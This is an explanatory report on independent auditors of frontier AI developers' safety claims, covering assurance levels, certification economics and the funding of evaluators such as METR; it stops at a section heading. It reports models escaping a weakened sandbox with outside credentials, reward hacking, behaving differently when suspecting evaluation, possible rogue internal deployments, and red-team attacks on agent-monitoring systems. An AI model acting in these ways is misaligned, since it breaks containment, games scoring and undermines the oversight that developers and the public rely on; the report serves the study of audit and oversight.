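# Independent AI auditors: market entry and their effect on developers' safety claims

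## What do independent AI auditors check, and why might anyone need them?

Independent AI auditors are outside bodies that check what frontier developers claim about the safety of their models and about their own conduct. Frontier developers are the few firms that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They usually publish a system card with each new model, a long document describing how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover the combined danger from its models. Outsiders mostly have to take these documents on trust. As of January 2026, no one was forcing the companies to run the tests or to report them to any particular standard, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

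Interest in outside checks grew sharply later that year. In September, executives of six technology companies signed a document that President Trump unveiled. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). What such an auditor would have to examine depends on the developer's claims.

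### Four kinds of safety claim

Some claims concern the harm a model could do if misused. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model has "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to making novel ones. Such claims can also be unflattering. OpenAI determined in November that its GPT-6.2 models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

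To settle a capability claim, an auditor would want trials in which skilled people attempt the dangerous work with and without the model, and a pass mark set before the results came in. Anthropic ran a roughly similar exercise with expert teams on a later model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company knew what score would have met the threshold. Without that score, outsiders who check the measurements still can't tell whether they support Anthropic's conclusion.

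Claims about model behaviour concern what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI states in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. To tell which, an auditor would need the transcripts and the flagging rules, and would then want to test the models on its own tasks.

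Even good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment) in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. But the new model's output also expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than that of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Auditors would therefore need records of real use as well as test results.

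Anthropic states that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" for Opus 5.5. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A failed search supports the claim that no such jailbreak exists only as far as the searchers were skilled and had time, while one successful attack would refute it. An auditor therefore needs to know who attacked the system, for how long and with what access, and should also mount a new attack.

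Auditors also check company practices. OpenAI says it has added misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference (runs in which the model can operate other software) in its external deployment of Astra. A tester with an ordinary account could learn almost nothing about whether this is true by prompting Astra, because the evidence is in logs, system settings and what staff report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also discusses company practices, including the monitoring of internal use and the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

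Developers also combine these claims into one overall judgement. Anthropic's risk report bases its assessment of misalignment on eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An auditor would be useful for finding errors in such judgements before an incident reveals them.

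### Evaluation, audit, certification and ranking

People use the terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them separately. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, done so that others can rely on the stated information or know that the organisation meets a standard. A team that runs hacking tests on a model and publishes the score has evaluated it. If the team also confirms that the developer's published figure is right and that customers receive the same model it tested, its work is closer to an audit.

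Certification adds a formal verdict with consequences. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes and opposes a scheme in which government sets safety standards and licenses private verifiers, and the developers they certify gain partial protection from liability.

A ranking compares products on a common test. The startup Gray Swan publishes one that covers reward hacking, or exploiting gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives some of the results: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A buyer could use those figures to choose between the models, but they do not establish whether either company's safety claims are accurate.

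All of this work can be first-party, when the developer does it, or third-party, when an outside body does. The distinction is not always clear. For example, when OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems, each was an outside body but also a competitor.

### What buyers cannot see

The case for outside checks begins with information asymmetry, meaning that developers know much more about their products than their customers do. A developer has the training records, unreleased versions and failed tests, while its customers have only the product and the system card. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can lead to adverse selection, in which poor-quality products drive out good ones, because careful developers pay for safety work while less cautious ones can make similar claims without spending as much.

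In many markets, buyers learn how good a product is by using it. They soon find out, for example, whether a coding assistant writes working code. But safety is largely a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, because the failures that matter most are rare. Suppose one model fails severely once in a million tasks and another once in 100,000. A customer who runs 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no severe failure from the safer model and a 90% chance of seeing none from the other. The victims of a severe failure, such as a cyberattack, may also not be customers.

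Customers do notice some effects of safety work. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, than with its predecessor, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Users can notice the drop in blocked requests within days, but they have no comparable way to test the safeguards' robustness. Commercial pressure will therefore tend to reward fewer blocks more reliably than robustness.

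By the same arithmetic, a tester would need about three million representative trials without a single severe failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in a million tasks. It is also hard to make trials representative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much beyond the specific settings of the test. Auditors therefore need evidence from other sources, including the model's internals and the company's records.

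Brundage and colleagues think it would help if developers published more, but that this would not be enough. Some details would assist attackers or competitors, and much of the rest needs expert interpretation. They propose an intermediary who sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion. However, a reader of that conclusion cannot easily judge the quality of the audit.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

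To make that quality easier to judge, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade the access, time and verification behind an auditor's conclusion. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine all of the model's internals, and grey-box access lies between the two. The last column gives Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026.

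| Level | Time | Main access | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some non-public information about the system | Achievable; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents and decision records; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
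| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements and can detect dangerous capabilities that standard methods reveal, or obvious gaps in the documents. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's evaluations and checks that the tested model is the deployed one, which can expose careless work and cherry-picked results. Neither level is likely to uncover deliberate fraud. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company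 determined to cheat.

An audit's level affects which of the four kinds of claim it can check. An AAL-1 audit can provide useful evidence about capabilities and safeguards. It is poorly suited to checking OpenAI's statement about monitoring all tool-using inference, because the auditor would mostly be reading OpenAI's description of its own system. At AAL-2, the auditor could question the people who run the monitoring and sample the records, but would still have to assume the sample was typical.

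Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. By their account, most evaluators in December 2025 had only an ordinary user's access, and assessments were one-off and focused far more on models than on companies. They count a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The readiness dates deserve some caution because they are forecasts that depend on investment, and because the paper's contributors include staff of evaluators, a testing company and an insurance firm, all of which could gain from a larger audit market.

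### What developers say assessments are for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier AI developers, lists three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The first is confirmation, in which outsiders examine the developer's own tests by re-running them, reviewing their design or tracing the reasoning from results to conclusion. The second is robustness, in which they test the model using methods they choose themselves, including attempts to break its safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff.

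Re-running a test to confirm its result often exposes coding errors, biased scoring or a result that changes with small differences in wording, according to the Forum. A reviewer may also find that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving rather than real offensive skill.

The Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity in busy periods. An outside tester thanked in a system card may therefore have provided a check on the developer or a service to it, and readers need to know which. In the Forum's account, the developer also decides when to engage assessors, doing so "where appropriate" and at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who can adjust the scope as problems emerge and who report to people outside the company. The two documents describe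 many of the same techniques but differ on whom the work serves, and the Forum's report expressly excludes broader AI auditing.

### Who would supply the checking?

A published audit helps every customer, insurer and investor who relies on the developer's safety claim, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay. The developer is the obvious buyer, but it is also the company being audited. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) called assessors' funding brittle, because many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

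Firms could enter the market for profit if large customers, insurers or investors began to insist on audits. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who led the auditing paper, told Kahn they might. Concern for its reputation gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but only if others eventually discover its mistakes, and when failures are rare, a bad audit can stay hidden for years. With philanthropic funding, the developer doesn't pay the auditor, but the sums are modest. Brundage's institute, which promotes auditing but does not conduct audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards two years' work by 14 staff. Qualified staff are also scarce, because the companies they would be auditing often make them lucrative offers.

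By October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to embed outside evaluators, but how to pay for them was still unsettled. "You need an ecosystem, you need a viable business model for this," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It is unclear whether profit, reputation or philanthropy can attract enough competent evaluators to keep developers' claims accurate.

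## How could an audit correct a safety claim and the price of an AI product?

Even if enough competent evaluators enter the market, their reports have to change what buyers pay, what developers claim, or both. Since 1970, economists have studied how information about quality affects prices. Their results differ sharply depending on who knows what and whether buyers can tell that a seller is withholding information.

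### One price for safe and unsafe products

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) made the example of used cars famous. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality on offer. Owners of good cars find that price too low and tend to keep their cars, so the average quality falls, and the price falls too.

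Akerlof shows that trade can stop altogether. Suppose cars vary evenly in quality, x, from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price p, owners sell only the cars they value at p or less, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. A buyer values the average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than the price whatever the price is, so nobody trades.

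The market for AI models is unlikely to vanish in this way, because customers can judge much of what they are buying and have to price only its safety as if it were average. Developers also choose how safe to make their models, whereas the quality of a used car is already fixed. Akerlof's more relevant point is that the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. If a developer spends more on testing its safeguards, buyers think slightly better of all similar models, including its competitors', but if it cuts the testing, it keeps the entire saving.

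Akerlof argued that guarantees, brand names and licensing can all help. Brand names work because disappointed customers can retaliate by buying less, but that threat is weak when failures are too rare for most customers to see. He also warned that the institutions that solve the problem tend to be few and can become powerful themselves.

### Why silence should be bad news

Eleven years later, two economists showed that sellers might reveal everything without outside help. In Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie, but can say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the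 box is empty.

The same reasoning applies to any group of sellers who stay silent about their quality. Buyers would pay all of them an average price, so the best seller would gain by revealing its quality. The average for the rest would then fall, giving the next best seller the same reason to reveal its own. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport them. In Grossman's model, the result holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never bought from it before, so the small number of frontier developers would not by itself prevent unravelling.

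AI safety claims fail to meet several of the conditions for unravelling. If unravelling worked in AI markets, customers would assume that a developer who left a dangerous-capability test out of its system card had got a bad result. Developers would then publish every result to avoid that suspicion, and the market would hardly need auditors. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, reports that unravelling often does not occur in practice.

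### Where AI safety claims fall short

Unravelling requires facts that someone can check. Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth, because the law punishes fraud or because they guarantee their statements. A seller can easily guarantee a diamond's weight, but not the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can say precisely what "best" means. AI developers make claims of both sorts. An auditor with enough access could check OpenAI's statement about monitoring tool-using inference directly, but could not settle Anthropic's CB-2 claim until the company committed to a pass mark.

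Disclosure must also be cheap. Grossman finds that the lemons problem returns if communicating and verifying the facts costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products. Smaller costs can also discourage disclosure. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) credits Verrecchia (1983) with showing that costly disclosure leads sellers with relatively low values to stay silent. For an AI developer, the main cost is that details may help attackers or competitors, so readers cannot tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad result or protecting a secret. The confidential intermediary that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce this cost.

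Grossman proposes warranties as another solution. A seller who promises to compensate buyers for every breakdown makes them indifferent to whether the product is good or bad, and a seller who offers less makes them suspicious. This works if both sides can observe the breakdown and the buyer does nothing to cause it. However, misuse of an AI model depends heavily on the user, and a warranty to customers would not cover anyone else's losses.

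Readers also have to know that the developer has the information. As Asseyer and Weksler explain, Dye (1985) showed that unravelling fails if some sellers may be uninformed, because sellers with bad news can then pass for sellers with no information. An AI developer may likewise be uninformed because it never ran a particular test, or ran one that settled nothing. Its system card would look much like that of a developer with a result to hide. In Milgrom's basic model, buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Only an auditor with access to an AI developer's testing logs would have much chance of verifying that statement.

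More disclosure does not help much if buyers cannot absorb it. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has 40 test results and a customer has time to read five. A sensible customer infers that the other 35 are no better than the worst of the five, but cannot tell how much worse they are. An auditor could help by selecting the five results that matter most.

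Choosing the test can be as useful to a developer as choosing which results to report. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both put the probability of guilt at 30%, so with no evidence the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor must report the full results of the investigation, but can design it so that it always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it will point to 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge, seeing even odds of guilt, is just willing to convict all 60, although the prosecutor has not lied or concealed anything. A developer that designs its own safety evaluation can similarly shape the outcome, even if it publishes everything. Confirming that the reported score is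 accurate would not solve this problem, so auditors also need to question the design of the test or run their own.

### How much would an auditor reveal?

Auditors have interests of their own. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studies a certifier that can discover a seller's private information and choose what to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

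*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier charging every seller the same fee has to group low-quality and high-quality sellers together, because a seller with a poor product will not pay much for a certificate that reveals its poor quality.

A certifier can earn more by revealing less about quality, as an example with three equally common products shows. The products are worth 40, 70 and 100 to buyers, who assume that anything without a certificate is worth 40. If the certifier reveals exact quality, the certificate is worth nothing to the first seller, 30 to the second and 60 to the third. A fee of 30 attracts two sellers and a fee of 60 attracts one, so the certifier earns an average of 20 per seller in the market either way. If it reveals only that a product is better than the worst, buyers will pay 85 for a certified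 product, halfway between 70 and 100. Both of the better sellers will then pay up to 45 for the certificate, which raises the certifier's average earnings to 30.

An AI auditor in this position would prefer to sell a "meets baseline safety practices" certificate to almost every developer. The certificate could be accurate, but customers would learn from it only that a developer was not among the worst.

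Pollrich and Strausz find that the certifier could make the same profit with full disclosure if it charged more for better certificates. In the example, it would charge 0, 30 and 60. But regulators have blamed this kind of pricing for the inflated credit ratings that preceded the 2007–09 financial crisis, because it rewards agencies for generous ratings. Some reformers proposed flat fees, which remove that reward but, in this model, also make the market less transparent.

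Lizzeri finds that competition can instead lead certifiers to reveal everything. In the example above, the seller of the best product receives 85, pays 45 and keeps 40. A rival certifier could offer to certify the product's exact quality for 20, leaving the seller with 80. After that seller switched, buyers would realise that the other certified product was worth only 70. This reasoning assumes that the rival reports honestly, so it would not hold under report shopping, in which a company picks whichever auditor or report is most favourable to it.

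Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail grades can inform the public better than exact scores, because more sellers agree to be graded. Asseyer and Weksler reach a related conclusion for sellers who do not initially know their own quality, which describes many AI developers fairly well. In their model, a profit-seeking certifier offers a precise test at a fee so high that only some sellers buy it. A less precise test would leave the market better informed. They note that Energy Star, an American label with three possible outcomes, covers 96% of the US dishwasher market, while only about half of US municipal bonds carry a credit rating. Dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence. Still, buyers might learn less from a demanding audit that only the most careful developer accepts than from a simpler one that every frontier developer accepts.

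### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose 70% of developers' safety claims are true. An audit catches 60% of the false ones and wrongly fails 5% of the true ones. A product is worth 100 to a buyer if the claim is true and 40 if it is false. Buyers know all this and pay what the product is worth on average. Without an audit, the price is:

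0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 40 = 82

The audit ends either in a clean report or in an adverse finding, meaning a conclusion that the claim is false or unsupported. Out of 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| Result | Claim true | Claim false | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report | 665 | 120 | 785 | 84.7% |
| Adverse finding | 35 | 180 | 215 | 16.3% |
| All claims | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70.0% |

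Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the shares in the last column. For a clean report:

P(true | clean) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.665 / 0.785 ≈ 0.847

Price = 0.847 × 100 + 0.153 × 40 ≈ 91

For an adverse finding:

P(true | adverse) = (0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.035 / 0.215 ≈ 0.163

Price = 0.163 × 100 + 0.837 × 40 ≈ 50

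The average price across all 1,000 products is still 82, so the audit moves money from developers with false claims to those with true ones without making AI products more expensive overall. Allowing for the auditor's mistakes, a developer with a true claim can expect a price of about 89, and one with a false claim about 66.

That gap of 23 is the reward for making a claim true. Without the audit there is no reward, since buyers pay 82 either way. Even with the audit, the reward is well below the 60 that a true claim adds to the product's value. A developer would pay for safety work costing 20 per product but refuse work costing 40, although buyers would gain more than 40 from it. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find the same pattern in a formal model: a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide quality, but they still provide less than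 they would if buyers had full information. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier that reveals almost nothing may do well when quality is fixed, but sellers who can choose their quality need some disclosure to make investing worthwhile.

Now suppose that half of the adverse findings turn into clean reports, perhaps because developers persuade auditors to soften their conclusions. Of the 215 adverse findings, 107.5 on average change sides, and 90 of these concern false claims. The calculation for a clean report becomes:

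P(true | clean) = (0.665 + 0.0175) / (0.785 + 0.1075) = 0.6825 / 0.8925 ≈ 0.765

Price = 0.765 × 100 + 0.235 × 40 ≈ 86

If buyers know about the softening, developers who earned their clean reports lose about 5 each, because buyers cannot distinguish those reports from the softened ones. Buyers who do not know about it keep paying 91 for products worth 86 on average.

The next table compares several audits. The last column gives the difference between the average prices a developer can expect with a true claim and with a false one, assuming buyers know how the audit works.

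| Audit | Price after clean report | Price after adverse finding | Reward for a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82, with no report | – | 0 |
| Catches 60% of false claims | 91 | 50 | 23 |
| Same audit, half of adverse findings softened | 86 | 50 | 10 |
| Catches 20% of false claims | 84 | 62 | 3 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 40 | 60 |

If the auditor softens half of its adverse findings, the reward falls from 23 to 10. The reward is smaller still if the audit catches only 20% of false claims, even when the auditor reports them honestly. Evaluators with only an ordinary user's access may catch that few.

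Whether developers would volunteer for an audit depends on how buyers view unaudited products. If unaudited products still sell for 82, only developers who expect to pass will volunteer. A developer who knows its claim is false will refuse, since an audit would lower its expected price to 66. If buyers take the lack of an audit as a sign of a false claim and pay only 40, the same developer will want an audit, because its false claim has a 40% chance of passing. Sceptical buyers can therefore lead developers to seek audits without any legal requirement.

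The example also considers only the buyer. Suppose a false claim reduces the product's value to its buyer only from 100 to 90, because other people would suffer most of the harm. The unaudited price is then 97, and the same audit moves it to about 98 after a clean report and 92 after an adverse finding. The auditor learns as much as before, but the developer loses little from an adverse finding. These numbers may be more realistic than the original ones for claims about catastrophic misuse.

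### Five links between an error and its correction

The worked example assumes that buyers see each finding, believe it and adjust what they pay. In practice, correcting a false claim takes five steps: an auditor detects it, the finding is published, people believe the finding, someone whose response matters to the developer acts on it, and the developer revises the claim.

How many false claims an auditor detects depends on its access, time and skill. In the example, the auditor detects 180 of the 300. An audit that takes many months may finish after the developer has released a newer model.

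Whether a finding is published depends partly on the contract. If the developer can remove passages from the report or prevent its release, outsiders may never learn of a correct finding. When half of the adverse findings are softened, only 90 of the 300 false claims lead to a published adverse finding.

Readers then have to believe the finding. They need to know roughly how often the auditor is wrong, since in the example even an honest adverse finding is mistaken about one time in six, and how often its clean reports hide a problem. Both are easier to judge if the auditor publishes its methods and record of errors, and harder if the developer disputes the finding, especially if the developer has evidence that nobody else can see.

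An audit changes the price only if people who believe its findings can act on them. A large customer can cancel a contract, an insurer can raise a premium or refuse cover, and an investor can demand changes. A regulator can act even when the buyer has little at stake. Thousands of worried readers with no such power may have no effect on the developer's income. Whether customers, insurers and investors do react is an empirical question.

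The last step is revision. A developer could repair a safeguard so that its claim becomes true. It could instead reword "our safeguards prevent this attack" as "our testers did not find this attack in 200 hours", which corrects the claim but leaves the product as dangerous as before. Rewording the claim will usually be cheaper, unless buyers pay noticeably less for a product with the weaker claim.

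If belief, action and revision each followed the previous step half the time, the 90 published findings would lead to about 11 corrected claims out of the original 300. This is again only an illustration, and it leaves out corrections made before the system card comes out. An auditor can tell the developer about a problem beforehand, and the developer can fix it or drop the claim without any pressure from buyers. A count of published adverse findings would miss those corrections.

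## Who has entered the market, and how are they funded?

As of late 2026, only a few organisations examine frontier models closely enough to check developers' safety claims, and most of them are small. They include nonprofits, startups, consultancies and government institutes. Some raised large sums in 2026, mainly from donors and venture capitalists rather than from selling safety audits.

### METR and other nonprofits

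METR is the most prominent evaluator. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It grew out of the evaluation work of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and separated from it in 2023.

At first, METR worked with developers informally. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had piloted "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but did not yet have formal arrangements with them.

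METR had much more access by 2026. For the study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

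METR also assesses individual developers. Its *Updates* lists eight such assessments between January and early November 2026, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. Most are reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or tests of models before release. In the other two, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, evaluators spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found new weaknesses both times.

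Developers don't pay METR for this work. METR says it is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and by a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the EU. Developers do give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they bill for the use of their models, so it still relies on them for something it would otherwise have to buy.

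METR's budget has grown quickly. In late 2025, METR asked donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) for about $15 million, split equally among three programmes. The following August, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures may not be directly comparable, since donors can spread a commitment over several years, but METR clearly has far more to spend than before.

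Finding people to spend it on has been harder. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the new money. The shortage covers many different skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, as reported by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

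AI models might eventually do some of this work, but a recent METR test suggests they are not ready to design evaluations. METR asked models to invent new ones, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The other nonprofits tend to specialise. Transluce, led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave. In August it reported that frontier models act slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and answer more cautiously when the user appears to be an employee of an AI lab. SecureBio tests models on dangerous biology. Miles Brundage founded AVERI to promote auditing.

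Some nonprofits have far less funding than METR. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, lists grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for evaluations of whether AI models manipulate people. Private donors are paying for FAR.AI to develop its tests for a consortium that serves the European AI Office. Founders Pledge says the office lacks the capacity to enforce the relevant standards itself.

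### Startups that sell evaluations

Vals AI builds benchmarks that measure how well models do professional work such as legal research. It was founded in 2024 and raised $5 million that year, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. In August 2026 it raised another $40 million at a $400 million valuation, its law firm announced (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Over the year, Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30.

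The company also says its revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. This growth rate is weak evidence of the company's size, because a startup's revenue can multiply quickly from a very low base. It is even weaker evidence of demand for safety audits, because customers who want to know which model drafts better contracts are buying a different service.

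LMArena's sales show how much developers will pay for that kind of service. The company collects the preferences of millions of people who use AI models on its site and sells evaluations to companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI, which use them to improve their products. LMArena (2026) says that its sales reached an annual rate of more than $30 million less than four months after it launched its first commercial product. In January 2026 it raised $150 million, about twice what METR's donors committed over six months.

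Developers have a reason to buy such evaluations because their customers can judge performance far more easily than safety. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, complained that existing evaluations "all lean into that performance-only view of the world" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

A few startups sell safety and security work to frontier developers. Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, appears as a security evaluator in 11 recent system cards, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. It plans to spend its new funding partly on closer relationships with frontier developers and partly on serving other businesses that use AI, which could make it less dependent on the developers.

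Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, raised $80 million in 2025. Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the internals of models, announced that year that Anthropic had invested in it. A developer can therefore own part of an evaluation company and also be its customer.

### Consultancies, certifiers and governments

Large professional firms can enter without raising money from donors or venture capitalists, because they already have staff, clients and income. Accenture entered through Faculty, its specialist AI business. In September, Anthropic announced that Faculty employees would work inside Anthropic, testing safeguards and assessing whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this work directly, although it says that governments or a shared pool should eventually fund evaluators. It was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits, which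 planned to use their own money to try parts of the same arrangement.

Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for a range of clients. Schellman certifies companies against formal standards. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers a company's policies and processes, so a certificate could support the claim that Anthropic has a procedure for assessing risks, but not that a particular model cannot help to build a novel weapon.

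Governments also have their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both began in 2023 under different names. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't need to win customers, but their budgets depend on politicians. The British institute also donates to METR, a nonprofit.

The table compares some of the main suppliers.

| Supplier | Main work | Size or recent money | Main sources of money |
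|---|---|---|---|
| METR (nonprofit) | Risk assessments, reviews of developers' reports, incident investigations | Fewer than 50 full-time staff; about $71 million committed in six months | Donors; a small EU contract |
| FAR.AI (nonprofit) | Tests for manipulation, among others | One grant of $500,000 | Donors |
| Vals AI (startup) | Benchmarks of professional tasks | About 30 staff; $40 million raised in August 2026 | Investors and customers |
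| LMArena (startup) | Comparisons of model performance | $150 million raised in January 2026 | Investors, developers and other businesses |
| Gray Swan (startup) | Security tests | $40 million raised | Investors and customers |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | Embedded tests of safeguards and behaviour | Part of a large consultancy | Anthropic, for its embedded work there |

### A small market inside a larger one

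Even the best-funded evaluators are far smaller than the companies they assess. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, more than 2,000 times their valuation of Vals AI three months later. The leading developers have each raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. A developer that had raised $20 billion could cover METR's $71 million with less than 0.5% of that sum. The cost of outside evaluation is therefore unlikely to deter these developers, but a single contract from one of them could transform an evaluator's finances.

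Official statistics can make the market look much larger. The UK government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms in Britain that supply AI assurance (services that help show whether AI systems are trustworthy). It classed 84 of them as specialists and estimated that the 524 firms together generated about £1 billion.

Those figures cover a broad trade that includes advice on regulation, software for monitoring AI systems and checks on ordinary business tools. Competition depends on how many suppliers a particular customer could switch to. A bank may have dozens of candidates to check its lending software for bias. But if Anthropic wants someone to attack the system that monitors its internal agents, it has very few options, because the work requires rare skills and Anthropic must trust the evaluator with its secrets.

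The small frontier market is divided by specialty. A team that tests models' knowledge of biological viruses cannot easily replace one that tests their hacking ability, and neither could take over METR's reviews of risk reports at short notice. A developer might work with six evaluators and still have only one realistic candidate for each job.

### Why the money arrived in 2026

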